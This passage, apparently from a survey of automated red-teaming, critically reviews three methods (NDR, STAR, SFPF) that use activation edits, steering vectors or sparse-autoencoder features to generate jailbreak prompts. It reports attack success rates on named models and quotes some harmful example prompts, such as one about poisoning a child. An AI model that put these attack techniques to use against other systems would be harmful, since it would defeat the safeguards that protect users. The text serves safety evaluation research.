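Han and colleagues rewrote the 2,065 test prompts with NDR and sent the results to seven target models. They compared NDR with the unedited ("raw") prompts and seven other methods, each producing the same number of prompts. TextAttack, a text augmentation toolkit, makes small changes to existing prompts. Two methods use a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, one prompting it with five random examples and the other fine-tuning it on red-team prompts. A fourth method embeds requests in a chain of utterances, and a fifth uses Bayesian optimization to find promising edits by querying the target. The last two use reinforcement learning, one with a curiosity reward.

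The judge was BAD, a classifier of unsafe dialogue. The table gives the average ASR over three runs.

| Target | Raw prompts | NDR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-3B | 46.59% | 62.89% | 61.60% (Bayesian optimization) |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 41.45% | 63.16% | 70.35% (curiosity reward) |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.61% | 46.86% | 44.37% (Bayesian optimization) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.37% | 5.78% | 5.00% (curiosity reward) |
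| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.53% | 2.60% | 1.57% (fine-tuning) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58% | 1.90% | 1.89% (Bayesian optimization) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.21% | 2.00% | 3.07% (reinforcement learning) |

NDR has a higher attack success rate than the raw prompts on every target, by 13 to 22 points on the three weakest. It has the highest rate of any method on five of the seven targets, though the second-best method varies by target and the lead on Qwen is only 0.01 points. On Dolly, it scores below the curiosity method, whose results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 6.38 points). On the DeepSeek model, it ranks fourth, behind ordinary reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimization and fine-tuning.

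These results are more impressive because NDR uses no information about its targets. Its success information comes from ratings of Anthropic's 2022 assistants, and all seven targets receive the same prompts, whereas Bayesian optimization and both reinforcement-learning methods adapt to each target. A team could therefore generate a set of NDR prompts once, without querying any target, and use it on many models.

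Attack success rates are low on the safer models. An ASR of 2.60% on Llama 2 means about 54 of 2,065 prompts succeeded, compared with 11 raw prompts. On Qwen, the count rises from about 12 to 39. With so few successes, the judge's false positives could make up much of the difference. On Qwen, false positives can be at most 0.58% of raw prompts, which is the measured ASR, but they could be more common on NDR's prompts because BAD scores the prompt and reply together, so a crude prompt could make a harmless reply look worse.

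Some of the published examples are mild. One "unsafe" reply from GPT-3.5 suggests covering a neighbour's car with sticky notes. One from Qwen is a tame joke about a girl from the "Great White House". The appendix also lists two of NDR's prompts, with the same BlenderBot replies, as both successes and failures. This is probably an editing mistake, but it makes the examples harder to interpret.

Han and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings. Six annotators rated replies from four of the targets as safe, partly risky or unsafe, using 100 sampled prompts for each method and target. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52.

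| Target | Raw prompts | NDR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-3B | 45.0% | 58.5% | 48.5% (Bayesian optimization) |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 65.0% | 69.0% | 74.5% (curiosity reward) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.5% | 19.5% | 18.0% (curiosity reward) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% (reinforcement learning) |

The overall picture is similar, but samples of a hundred leave a margin of error of several points on each figure. NDR's gain over the raw prompts is clear on GPT-3.5 and plausible on BlenderBot, but the gains on Dolly and Qwen are too small to distinguish from chance. Human raters also judged 19.5% of GPT-3.5's replies unsafe, compared with 5.78% for the classifier, a gap Han and colleagues attribute to BAD missing subtle cases. In one comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the choice of judge and cutoff changed which of two models looked safer.

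All seven targets are small or old by 2026 standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how well NDR's prompts would work against current models.

### What the edit does to fluency and variety

Although NDR changes the hidden states drastically, its prompts have a lower mean perplexity under GPT-2-large (38.21) than the raw prompts (85.39). Han and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers may have sacrificed fluency to attack more effectively. Typing errors, fragments and unusual names could also raise the average for human prompts, while a decoder tends to produce likely words.

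NDR's prompts are mostly grammatical but do not always make sense. One asks how to break a door "without a fuse", and another asks for insults for someone with a huge pipe bomb.

Compared with Bayesian optimization, NDR makes a tradeoff for its fluency. The two methods have nearly the same ASR on BlenderBot, Dolly and Qwen, according to the classifier.

| Method | BLEU with source | BERTScore with source | Perplexity |
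|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | 0.59 | 0.96 | 399.97 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.56 | 0.95 | 221.43 |
| NDR, µ = 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 38.21 |
| Prompting with five random examples | 0.01 | 0.86 | 13.25 |

Bayesian optimization keeps much of the source's wording, whereas NDR produces smoother text but keeps hardly any of the source's phrasing (BLEU 0.03). By both similarity measures, NDR's prompts are barely closer to their sources than prompts from a language model that saw five random examples and had no particular source to rewrite. Han and colleagues count this low similarity as diversity, but it would also result if most of the original request had disappeared.

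They then varied µ from 0 to 1. This parameter works in the opposite direction from the steering strength α of an additive edit, since a lower µ means a stronger edit. As µ rises, the decoder receives more of Oh, and several things change together:

- The prompts become more similar to their sources, by both BLEU and BERTScore.
- Their perplexity goes up.
- The prompts become more different from each other, as a falling Self-BLEU shows.
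- The ASR mostly goes down, although for some targets it first reaches a peak near µ = 0.2.

There is therefore a trade-off between attack success and variety, much as in reinforcement learning. With a low µ, the prompts succeed more often but are more alike, and Han and colleagues write that these prompts gather near the target's weaknesses. A team that wants a varied set, or prompts closer to the originals, has to accept a lower success rate and less predictable text.

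The sweep shows the direction of these changes more reliably than their size. For Vicuna, the plotted ASR stays between roughly 28% and 42%, but the figure in the main results is 46.86% at µ = 0.2. Han and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The strongest edit reduces variety and loses original meaning but preserves fluency, probably because NDR changes the decoder's input and not the decoder itself. T5's decoder predicts each word from the encoder's vectors and the words it has already written, so it can still continue its own sentence fluently if the vectors become less informative. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes an extreme case of this in models that learn to write text from a compressed vector. The decoder sometimes ignores the vector and becomes an ordinary language model. NDR's decoder still uses its input, since the prompts change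 with µ, but it may rely on it much less when µ is low.

### Whether success and meaning came apart

Han and colleagues conclude from the sweep that Ov holds the success information and Oh the semantic information, as they had hypothesized. When µ is close to 0, the decoder receives almost only Ov, and the prompts often succeed but keep little of the source's content. Adding Oh restores the content and lowers the ASR. The hypothesis does predict this pattern, and a gradual trend over many values of µ is better evidence than a single comparison.

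However, the pattern could also arise simply because Ov has so few dimensions. The vectors in T5-base have 768 dimensions. W has one row per rating level, and there are four levels with the zeros left out, so its row space has at most four dimensions and Oh keeps the other 764 or more. At µ = 0, a 20-token prompt reaches the decoder as the equivalent of at most 80 numbers instead of 15,360. Keeping almost any four directions and dropping the rest would lose most of the content, whether or not those four were related to success. The low similarity at µ = 0 is therefore poor evidence that Ov is free of semantic information.

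NDR also shrinks the vectors overall, which could be part of why it works. As a rough illustration, if a token's vector has about the same magnitude in every direction, its four rating dimensions hold around 0.5% of its squared length. With µ = 0.2, the edited vector then has only about 22% of the original length, and most of it still comes from Oh. The rating directions may hold a larger share in practice. Attention scores depend on the size of these vectors, so shrinking them makes the decoder less able to distinguish the source's individual words.

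When the decoder has little information about the source prompt, it may fall back on the most common kind of prompt in its training. Han and colleagues did not test this inference, but several details fit it. Training deletes the first words of a prompt most often, so the decoder is frequently trained to write typical openings, and many of the published outputs begin with phrases such as "What are some ways" or "Can you help me". Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some crowdworkers repeatedly used one template, which asks for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. NDR's examples include prompts of exactly this form. The rise in Self-BLEU at low µ also fits, since a decoder that depends less on its sources should write more similar prompts.

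The best argument for the original hypothesis is that falling back on typical prompts would not automatically produce a high ASR. NDR's prompts succeed more often than the average human prompt, and more often than those of the two other methods that imitate red-team prompts without any rating directions. Of these, the fine-tuned model reached 41.81% on BlenderBot and 12.49% on Vicuna, and prompting with five examples reached 31.06% and 34.48%. However, both methods use a different language model, and the fine-tuned one sampled so randomly that its mean perplexity was 1,135. And if the most common types of request in the data happen to be the ones that work, a decoder that returns to them would do well without any success information.

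Removing random directions could help decide between these explanations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of control for INLP. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech from the hidden states of the language model BERT lowered its accuracy in predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions, 585, lowered it to 56.5%, so a good part of the damage came from the number of directions alone.

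Later results make the control look even more necessary. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of them, removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions INLP selected. They also found that removing between 12 and 45 random directions left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.7% or more.

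Removing four directions, as NDR does in training, may therefore deprive the decoder of very little information. Carefully chosen directions can matter more than random ones, but the decoder's main task is probably to fill in the deleted words, not to restore missing success information.

NDR's writing stage is closer to an experiment by Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only the directions their classifiers had picked out. As they added more of these directions, accuracy mostly rose faster and more steadily than with random ones. But results with random directions varied widely. With three of them, accuracy sometimes matched a model's original level and sometimes fell far below it. Rozanova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with several random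 subspaces of the same size.

Han and colleagues report no such comparison. One could replace W's rows with four random directions, train the decoder in the same way and measure the ASR at each µ. As a second control, one could give the decoder a shrunken copy of OE, with no extra weight on Ov. If either control worked as well as NDR, the rating directions would not be responsible for the gain, but if both did clearly worse, the claim about success information would be much stronger.

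The paper also does not report how accurately W predicts the ratings. Always guessing the top rating would be right about 41% of the time, and W would have to do better than this for it to make sense to call its row space "success". Even if W is accurate, its accuracy could come from the topics of the prompts. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. A classifier can use such differences to predict the rating, and its directions would then also carry semantic information.

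Some success information may also remain in Oh, because projecting once removes only what one classifier uses. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a new classifier can often recover the property from what remains. A stricter test of the hypothesis would be to train a second classifier on Oh and see whether it could still predict the ratings. If it could, a more thorough method might separate the two parts better. LEACE, one of the alternatives that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend over INLP, provably removes all linear information about a property. Topic would still be a problem, because any method that removes everything associated with success will also remove whatever part of the topic predicts success.

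### When a new prompt asks for something else

The published prompt pairs show how far NDR's output can move from the source prompt. A request for a pirated copy of a pop album became a request for a joke about a girl. A question about how someone's wife was doing, which was hardly malicious, became one about getting marijuana for a friend. A request for a joke about a nationality became a question about pranks on a neighbour's car. Other pairs stay closer. For example, a prompt about an offensive Belgian term became one about an offensive French term with the same first letter.

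Han and colleagues use two pairs of prompts to interpret success information. In one, a parent's plan to put laxatives in a daughter's food becomes a question about poisoning a child, with a claim that the speaker wants to try it on themselves. They note that the new prompt is more indirect and polite, has a more complex structure and offers an excuse, and they conclude that success information relates to grammar, pragmatics and rhetoric. But the request also changed, from laxatives to poison, and the new one is arguably more harmful. Isolating the effect of phrasing would require pairs that ask for the same thing in different ways.

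The change of topic also complicates the comparison with the raw prompts. Because BAD is not given the original prompt, the ASR rises when NDR replaces a request with an easier one. The gains of 13 to 22 points on the weaker targets could come from better wording, easier requests or both. Comparing success rates within each topic would help separate the two causes.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A team that wants more examples of unsafe replies for training can use prompts on any harmful topic, and NDR can produce them with little compute after an initial ten hours of training on two A100 graphics processors. But if a team needs to know whether a model will help with a particular kind of fraud, it can't assume that the rewritten questions are still about that fraud.

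## Sampling new attack strategies from steering vectors (STAR)

NDR edits the hidden states of an old prompt, so the request often changes along with the wording. STAR, the method of Liu and colleagues, edits the activations of a model that is not given the request. This model generates only a strategy, a short description of a general way to disguise a harmful request. A second model then generates the test case from the strategy and a request.

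STAR is meant to prevent strategy collapse, Liu and colleagues' term for the loss of variety common in automated red teaming. Rewarding variety may not be enough, since *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that writer models can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a handful of strategies. STAR instead gets its variety from random steering vectors.

### Learning a vector for each strategy

STAR starts with 100 seed strategies written by a language model and learns a steering vector for each by gradient descent. Each vector starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it to make the steered model more likely to write the corresponding strategy, while the model's weights stay fixed. Liu and colleagues argue that a difference of means is hard to use here because jailbreak strategies rarely have a clear opposite.

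Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) made the first steering vectors for transformers this way in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They learned a separate vector for each of many sentences. Adding a sentence's vector to the hidden states of GPT-2, a small model, made it reproduce that sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU above 99.

For STAR, such precision is a drawback, because a vector that reproduces one description word for word may capture its phrasing more than its idea. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, recalls that in an older type of network, one vector could store even random strings of up to 28 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore have a model write 100 paraphrases of each seed strategy and fit a single vector v to all of them. The loss is

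L = −(1/M) Σᵢ (1/|tᵢ|) Σⱼ log P(tᵢ[j] | I, tᵢ[1 : j−1]; v)

Here M is the number of paraphrases, tᵢ is the i-th paraphrase, |tᵢ| is its length in tokens and tᵢ[j] is its j-th token. I is a general instruction to write a jailbreak strategy, the same for every seed. The loss is the average negative log-probability of a paraphrase's tokens, given the instruction and the preceding tokens, averaged over all paraphrases. For one paraphrase, this is the logarithm of its perplexity, so v is trained to make the paraphrases as predictable as possible to the steered model. If the typical probability of a token rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92. Since the instruction doesn't mention any particular strategy, v has to encode what distinguishes this one from others.

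Even without an opposite for each strategy, a difference of means could use the other 99 strategies as the negative examples. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *The Assistant Axis* with 275 characters, such as a jester or an editor. For each character, they averaged a model's hidden states while it answered in character, then subtracted the mean across all characters. Gradient descent has the advantage of directly optimizing the text the steered model writes, but Liu and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

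### Principal components and the sampling rule

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. One subtracts the mean µ from every vector. The first component, c₁, is the direction with the greatest variance, and c₂ is the direction at right angles to c₁ with the greatest remaining variance. Further components follow in the same way. Each has length 1 and a variance λᵢ. STAR makes a new steering vector by adding random amounts of the components to the mean:

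v_new = µ + Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ drawn from N(0, λᵢ)

N(0, λᵢ) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λᵢ, so the weights tend to be large for components along which the seed vectors differ a lot.

Suppose there are four seed vectors in two dimensions: (25, 20), (31, 12), (15, 0) and (9, 8). Their mean is (20, 10). The components are c₁ = (0.8, 0.6), with variance 100, and c₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), with variance 25. The weights therefore have standard deviations of 10 and 5. If the random draw gives w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −5, the new vector is

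(20, 10) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) − 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (27, 9).

The sampled vector matches none of the seeds but lies among them. A weight of 50 on c₂ would put it far from the seeds, but a weight ten standard deviations from the mean would almost never occur.

Liu and colleagues call the components "strategy primitives" and list dimensionality reduction as one advantage of PCA, but it hardly reduced the dimensions here. They needed 98 components to explain 99% of the variance, and 100 vectors have at most 99 components after the mean is subtracted. Since 97 components were not enough, the last two of the 99 must together account for more than 1% of the variance. Each of the first 98 therefore accounts for more than 0.5%, compared with about 1% if all the shares were equal. Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance in several hundred character vectors. The thresholds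 differ, but the characters seem to have much more in common than the strategies do.

Some of the variance may come from the random starting points. Gradient descent moves a vector only in directions that affect the text, so the starting randomness in other directions remains and adds to the variance that PCA measures. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many such directions exist. When they added random directions at right angles to their steering vectors, the measured effect on traits such as formality barely changed. In one case, two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions had about the same effect, though perhaps only because neither did much.

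There is also evidence against this explanation. Subramani and colleagues learned eight vectors from different random starts for each of 20 sentences, and the vectors for each sentence clustered tightly. If STAR's vectors do the same, leftover randomness matters little. Relearning a few seeds from new starting points would show whether they do.

To interpret the components, Liu and colleagues set one weight to 1 and the others to 0, then read the strategies the model wrote. They associate the 1st component with authoritative roles, the 30th with fictional narratives, the 60th with step-by-step procedures and the 90th with analyzing a task instead of carrying it out. They do not show what the model writes from the mean vector alone, so it is hard to tell how much each component adds.

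### Why the samples should produce sensible text

The seed vectors were chosen during training because the model writes sensible descriptions with them. Sampling new vectors with the same mean and variances keeps them, on average, about as far from the mean as the seeds, and avoids large changes in directions where the seeds barely differ. This should make the model more likely to still write sensible text.

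The two-dimensional example makes this argument look stronger than it is. In 98 dimensions, a sample is typically about as far from any given seed as two seeds are from each other. Its length and mix of components are typical, but there is usually no seed nearby to show that the model works well at that point.

Liu and colleagues do not test the argument. They try no other variances and do not report how many sampled vectors produced unusable strategies. They also report no perplexity or other fluency measure for the strategies or the finished prompts, in the main paper or its appendices.

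In the closest earlier test, Subramani and colleagues took 4,000 learned vectors and sampled new ones from normal distributions with the same mean and variance in each coordinate. Only 5 of the 24 samples produced full sentences, while the other 19 produced only single tokens or phrases. Interpolating between learned vectors worked better and mostly gave grammatical text.

STAR has several advantages over that experiment. Subramani and colleagues sampled each coordinate independently, while PCA preserves the correlations between coordinates. STAR also uses a larger and newer model, Qwen3-4B, and gives it a written instruction that specifies the strategy's format. This instruction should keep the model on task even if a sampled vector means little.

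The published strategies are readable, but some of their wording is strange. One refers to "lithifying" (turning to stone) a directive, and another includes the phrase "micro-carving processes". A slightly different form of the second phrase appears in the finished prompt, so the sampling can affect the fluency of test cases even though another model writes them. Perplexity scores would need careful interpretation, because one category of strategy deliberately uses dense, meaningless jargon.

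### From strategy to prompt

Each strategy consists of a name, a sentence or two on the weakness it exploits, and a description of about 100 words. Another copy of Qwen3-4B turns the strategy into a prompt. Beutel and colleagues had already divided the work in a similar way, but without editing activations.

Liu and colleagues train the prompt writer with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair of request and strategy, the model writes 16 prompts. The target, Llama-2-7B, answers each one, and a judge scores the result from 0 to 3. GRPO then compares each score r with the rest of its group:

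advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a group of four prompts scores 3, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The successful prompt has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes prompts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group does not contribute to the update.

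The judge gives a 0 if the prompt no longer has the same goal as the original request, whatever the target replied. Otherwise, a refusal scores 1, an evasive or partial answer 2 and full compliance 3. The prompt writer therefore can't raise its reward by switching to an easier request, which was a weakness of NDR's evaluation. This safeguard depends on the training judge, which is again Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues checked their test judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, against human labels for 100 replies and found 92% agreement, but they report no such check for the training judge.

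The STAR paper describes the prompt writer as a "high-fidelity compiler" of strategies. However, the judge is not given the strategy, so the reward does not depend on whether the prompt follows it. The reward also has no term for fluency, though a penalty for moving too far from the original model should discourage gibberish.

### How diverse the strategies are

The diversity tests mainly compare STAR with *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which also keeps a library of strategies but finds them in text. A language model compares pairs of logged attacks and their scores, summarizes a strategy from them and adds it to the library if it is new. Liu and colleagues embedded 500 strategies from each method and measured the distances between them. They separately compared STAR with its own seeds and with plain prompting of Qwen3-4B, apparently using sets of 100.

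| Strategies | Mean pairwise distance | Mean distance to nearest neighbours | Clusters per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.3151 | 0.1354 | 0.168 |
| STAR | 0.5126 | 0.3548 | 0.396 |
| *Separate comparison* | | | |
| Plain prompting | 0.1599 | 0.0927 | 0.380 |
| Seed strategies | 0.3457 | 0.2341 | 0.390 |
| STAR, 100 seeds | 0.4971 | 0.3797 | 0.670 |
| STAR, 50 seeds | 0.3671 | 0.2614 | 0.450 |
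| STAR, 20 seeds | 0.1778 | 0.1292 | 0.230 |

STAR's strategies are much further apart than AutoDAN-Turbo's. The comparison with plain prompting shows the effect of the edit more clearly, because the same model writes both sets. In that comparison, steering roughly triples the mean distance between strategies. The result depends heavily on the seeds, however. With only 20 seeds, STAR barely beats plain prompting on distance and does worse on clusters.

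Surprisingly, STAR's strategies are 44% further apart than the seed strategies. The sampling rule gives the new vectors about the same spread as the seed vectors, so the extra distance must arise when the model turns vectors into text. Perhaps the model combines ideas in ways that no seed did. It may also write vaguer or stranger descriptions, which an embedding model would place far from everything else. Such descriptions would also raise the cluster count, because each outlier counts as its own cluster. To check, one could have the steered model write strategies from the 100 seed vectors. If these were already further apart than the original seeds, the steering rather than the sampling would account for part of the increase.

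Liu and colleagues also list several categories that they consider new, meaning absent from the 100 seeds, such as splitting a request into parts or posing it as a paradox. One category on the list, a form of code simulation, may not be new even in this sense, because the paper's overview diagram shows code simulation among the seeds.

### How often the prompts succeed

For the main tests, Liu and colleagues used 100 malicious questions from the DAN dataset, named after the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, and the 313 questions in the StrongREJECT benchmark. They selected the five most effective strategies for STAR and AutoDAN-Turbo, and the five most effective prompts for the other methods. The StrongREJECT columns give average scores.

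| Target | ASR, STAR | ASR, best rival | StrongREJECT, STAR | StrongREJECT, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.45 (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 0.93 | 0.46 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.77 | 0.40 (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 0.61 | 0.42 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.83 | 0.82 (GPTFuzz) | 0.96 | 0.69 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.86 (GPTFuzz) | 0.94 | 0.64 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
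| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.72 | 0.68 (GPTFuzz) | 0.74 | 0.50 (GPTFuzz) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.68 | 0.57 (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 0.81 | 0.32 (AutoDAN-Turbo) |

On the DAN questions, STAR has a large lead on the two Llama 2 models, one of which was its training target. On GPT-4-Turbo and both Gemini models, it is only 1 to 4 points ahead of GPTFuzz, which repeatedly mutates existing attack prompts. With 100 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. STAR's lead is much larger on StrongREJECT.

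Choosing the five best strategies matters little for STAR. With five random strategies for each question, its success rate was still 0.75 on Llama-2-7B. Having five attempts probably matters much more. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sent the targets 15 random prompts for each of 30 questions, and the average success rate fell to 23.1% on Llama-2-7B. If five independent attempts each had this chance, at least one would succeed 73% of the time, close to the 0.75 and 0.77 in the other tests.

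For a team that wants a large and varied set of test cases, these averages are more relevant than the results for the best five prompts. On GPT-4-Turbo, STAR's prompts succeeded 33.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 6.9% for GPTFuzz. GPTFuzz almost matches STAR when each method can use its best five prompts, but most of GPTFuzz's other prompts fail.

### What the activation edit contributes

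Several of the experiments each replace only one part of STAR. Together they show which part is responsible for the success rate on Llama-2-7B.

| Source of strategies | Prompt writer | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, five best | Trained | 0.77 |
| STAR, random | Trained | 0.75 |
| STAR, only 20 seeds | Trained | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no activation edit | Trained | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no activation edit | Trained | 0.64 |
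| Gemma-1.1-7B, no activation edit | Trained | 0.49 |
| STAR | Untrained, with examples | 0.41 |
| STAR | Untrained | 0.30 |

Without reinforcement learning, the ASR falls from 0.77 to 0.30. Reducing the seeds from 100 to 20 lowers the mean distance between strategies by almost two thirds but leaves the ASR about the same. Strategies that GPT-4-Turbo wrote without steering also do as well as STAR's. On this target, then, the trained prompt writer accounts for most of the success, and the extra variety from steering adds little or nothing.

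When Liu and colleagues trained the prompt writer against Llama-3.1-8B, its ASR was 0.96 on that model but dropped to 0.55 on Llama-2-7B. The steered model gets no information about the target, so this difference, too, presumably comes from what the prompt writer learned.

The strategies still matter, since those from Gemma lower the ASR to 0.49 with the same trained writer. STAR's may also have an advantage on other targets. Its random strategies averaged 75% across all seven models in this experiment, compared with 64% for GPT-4-Turbo's and 59% for Gemini's. But the prompt writer had trained on STAR's strategies, and might have done as well with another source's if it had trained on those.

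The paper never tests the whole method without the activation edit. The comparisons with seed strategies and plain prompting measure only diversity. One could train a second prompt writer on strategies from the unsteered Qwen3-4B, then compare the two writers on models that neither had trained against. A better test would copy the defence experiment of Kwon and colleagues. If the variety is useful, a target trained to resist STAR's prompts should also resist other attacks better than one trained on prompts from a narrower set of strategies.

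### From varied strategies to varied prompts

Some of the variety is lost when the second model writes the prompts. Liu and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each test question and compared only prompts for the same question. STAR had the highest mean pairwise distance at 0.4025, followed closely by GPTFuzz at 0.3772, while AutoDAN-Turbo had 0.2905. On two measures of how evenly prompts are spread across clusters, STAR ranked fourth of the five methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second model has a recognizable style, whatever strategy it receives. This fits with its training, which rewards success but not variety.

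They also combined STAR with GPTFuzz, using 100 of STAR's strategies as starting points for GPTFuzz's mutations and STAR's prompt writer to turn the results into prompts. The ASR rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.83 to 0.87 on GPT-4-Turbo. If these tests used the same 100 questions, the gains are only two and four extra successes. The mean distance between strategies fell slightly, from 0.497 to 0.474, but the number of clusters per 100 strategies dropped from 67 to 43. Liu and colleagues recommend the hybrid to teams that have enough budget and can accept less variety. For a team that wants broad coverage, a few more successes are probably not worth losing about a third of the clusters.

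## Perturbing sparse autoencoder features to rewrite prompts (SFPF)

STAR's steering vectors shift a whole hidden state, and their individual components are hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues at hydrox.ai try to change only the parts of a hidden state that matter for an attack. Their Sparse Feature Perturbation Framework (SFPF), described in an August 2025 preprint, breaks the hidden states of an existing prompt into many features. It raises the features that are strong in successful attacks, then turns the result back into text.

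### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a longer list of feature activations, z, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of hidden states, so the decoder adds up directions, each weighted by the activation of its feature. Training minimizes

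loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the hidden state and its rebuilt version. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the hidden state exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with an activation of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favors the single feature.

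*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) explains that SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A single coordinate then responds to several unrelated concepts. A difference of means can also mix concepts, such as formality and sentence length. If an SAE recovered them separately, one could raise formality without changing sentence length. But the SAE's loss only measures reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, so nothing guarantees that a feature will match a concept.

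### Choosing and raising the features

Shu and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of about fifteen layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, using the outputs of the layers' MLPs. Each SAE has 12,288 features. The edit then takes five steps:

1. For each attack prompt that succeeded, average the hidden states over its tokens and encode the average.
2. Average the feature activations over all these prompts, and rescale the result to length 1.
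3. Make a mask m, which is 1 for every feature above a threshold and 0 for the rest.
4. Encode the hidden states of a new prompt and raise the selected features: z' = z + αm.
5. Decode z' into a new hidden state, which replaces the original.

With a linear decoder, the new hidden state is

ĥ = W_dec(z + αm) + b_dec = x̂ + αv,

where v is the sum of the selected features' directions. This is the ordinary additive edit, with the same vector for every token and every prompt. The SAE affects only how one arrives at v. (The formula in the preprint also applies ReLU to the decoder's output, which would rule out negative numbers in the new hidden state. Since the text describes a linear decoder, this may be a misprint.)

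The vector v may also combine many features. The squares of the averaged activations add up to 1, so up to 1,111 features could pass the preprint's example threshold of 0.03. The preprint does not report how many did.

Because the edit starts from x̂ instead of x, it also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) add this error back after editing, so that only the chosen feature changes. Discarding the error can itself lower attack success. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) passed the hidden states of six target models through SAEs without editing any feature. The median success rate of an attack that appends an optimized string to the prompt fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) therefore separate the effects of steering from those of reconstruction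 in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. The simplest way to do this for SFPF would be to rewrite the same prompts with α = 0, but Shu and colleagues report no such run.

The choice of features is also questionable, because the mask selects features that are strong in successful attacks without comparing them to failed attacks or harmless prompts. A feature that is active in almost any English instruction would also be selected. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose refusal-related features more carefully in their workshop paper *Look Before You Steer*. They compared how often each feature was active in safety-related prompts and in neutral text, then dropped features that hardly changed the model's output.

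Shu and colleagues present step 2 as clustering with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into k groups and represents each by its mean. They set k to 1, so the result is the mean of all the data wherever the algorithm starts. They ran it thirty times and took the tiny differences between runs, around 10⁻⁸, as a sign that the features are stable, but these differences are presumably rounding errors. Repeating the calculation on different samples of attack prompts would have tested stability.

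### Rebuilding the text from word embeddings

Most methods that edit hidden states let the model go on to generate text. SFPF instead reads a new prompt directly off the edited hidden states. At each position t, it compares the hidden state hₜ with the embedding E_v of every token v in the vocabulary and picks the closest:

ŷₜ = the token v with the highest cos(hₜ, E_v)

This top-1 variant may make the prompts less readable because it chooses each token independently. In ordinary generation, each token depends on the ones before it, which probably helped keep NDR's prompts fluent. In SFPF, neighboring positions can easily end up with the same word, or with words that do not fit together.

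There is also little reason to expect the output of an MLP in the middle of a network to lie near the right embedding. Even the closest token's embedding may be far from that output.

The top-10 variant finds the ten closest tokens, then picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the whole source prompt:

ŷₜ = the token v among the ten with the highest Σᵢ cos(E_v, E_xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the source. Suppose the source is "open the old lock", and the candidates at the third position include "old" and "lock". With invented but plausible similarities, the scores might be:

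| Candidate | Similarity to hₜ | Similarity to "open", "the", "old", "lock" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 1, 0.3 | 1.5 |
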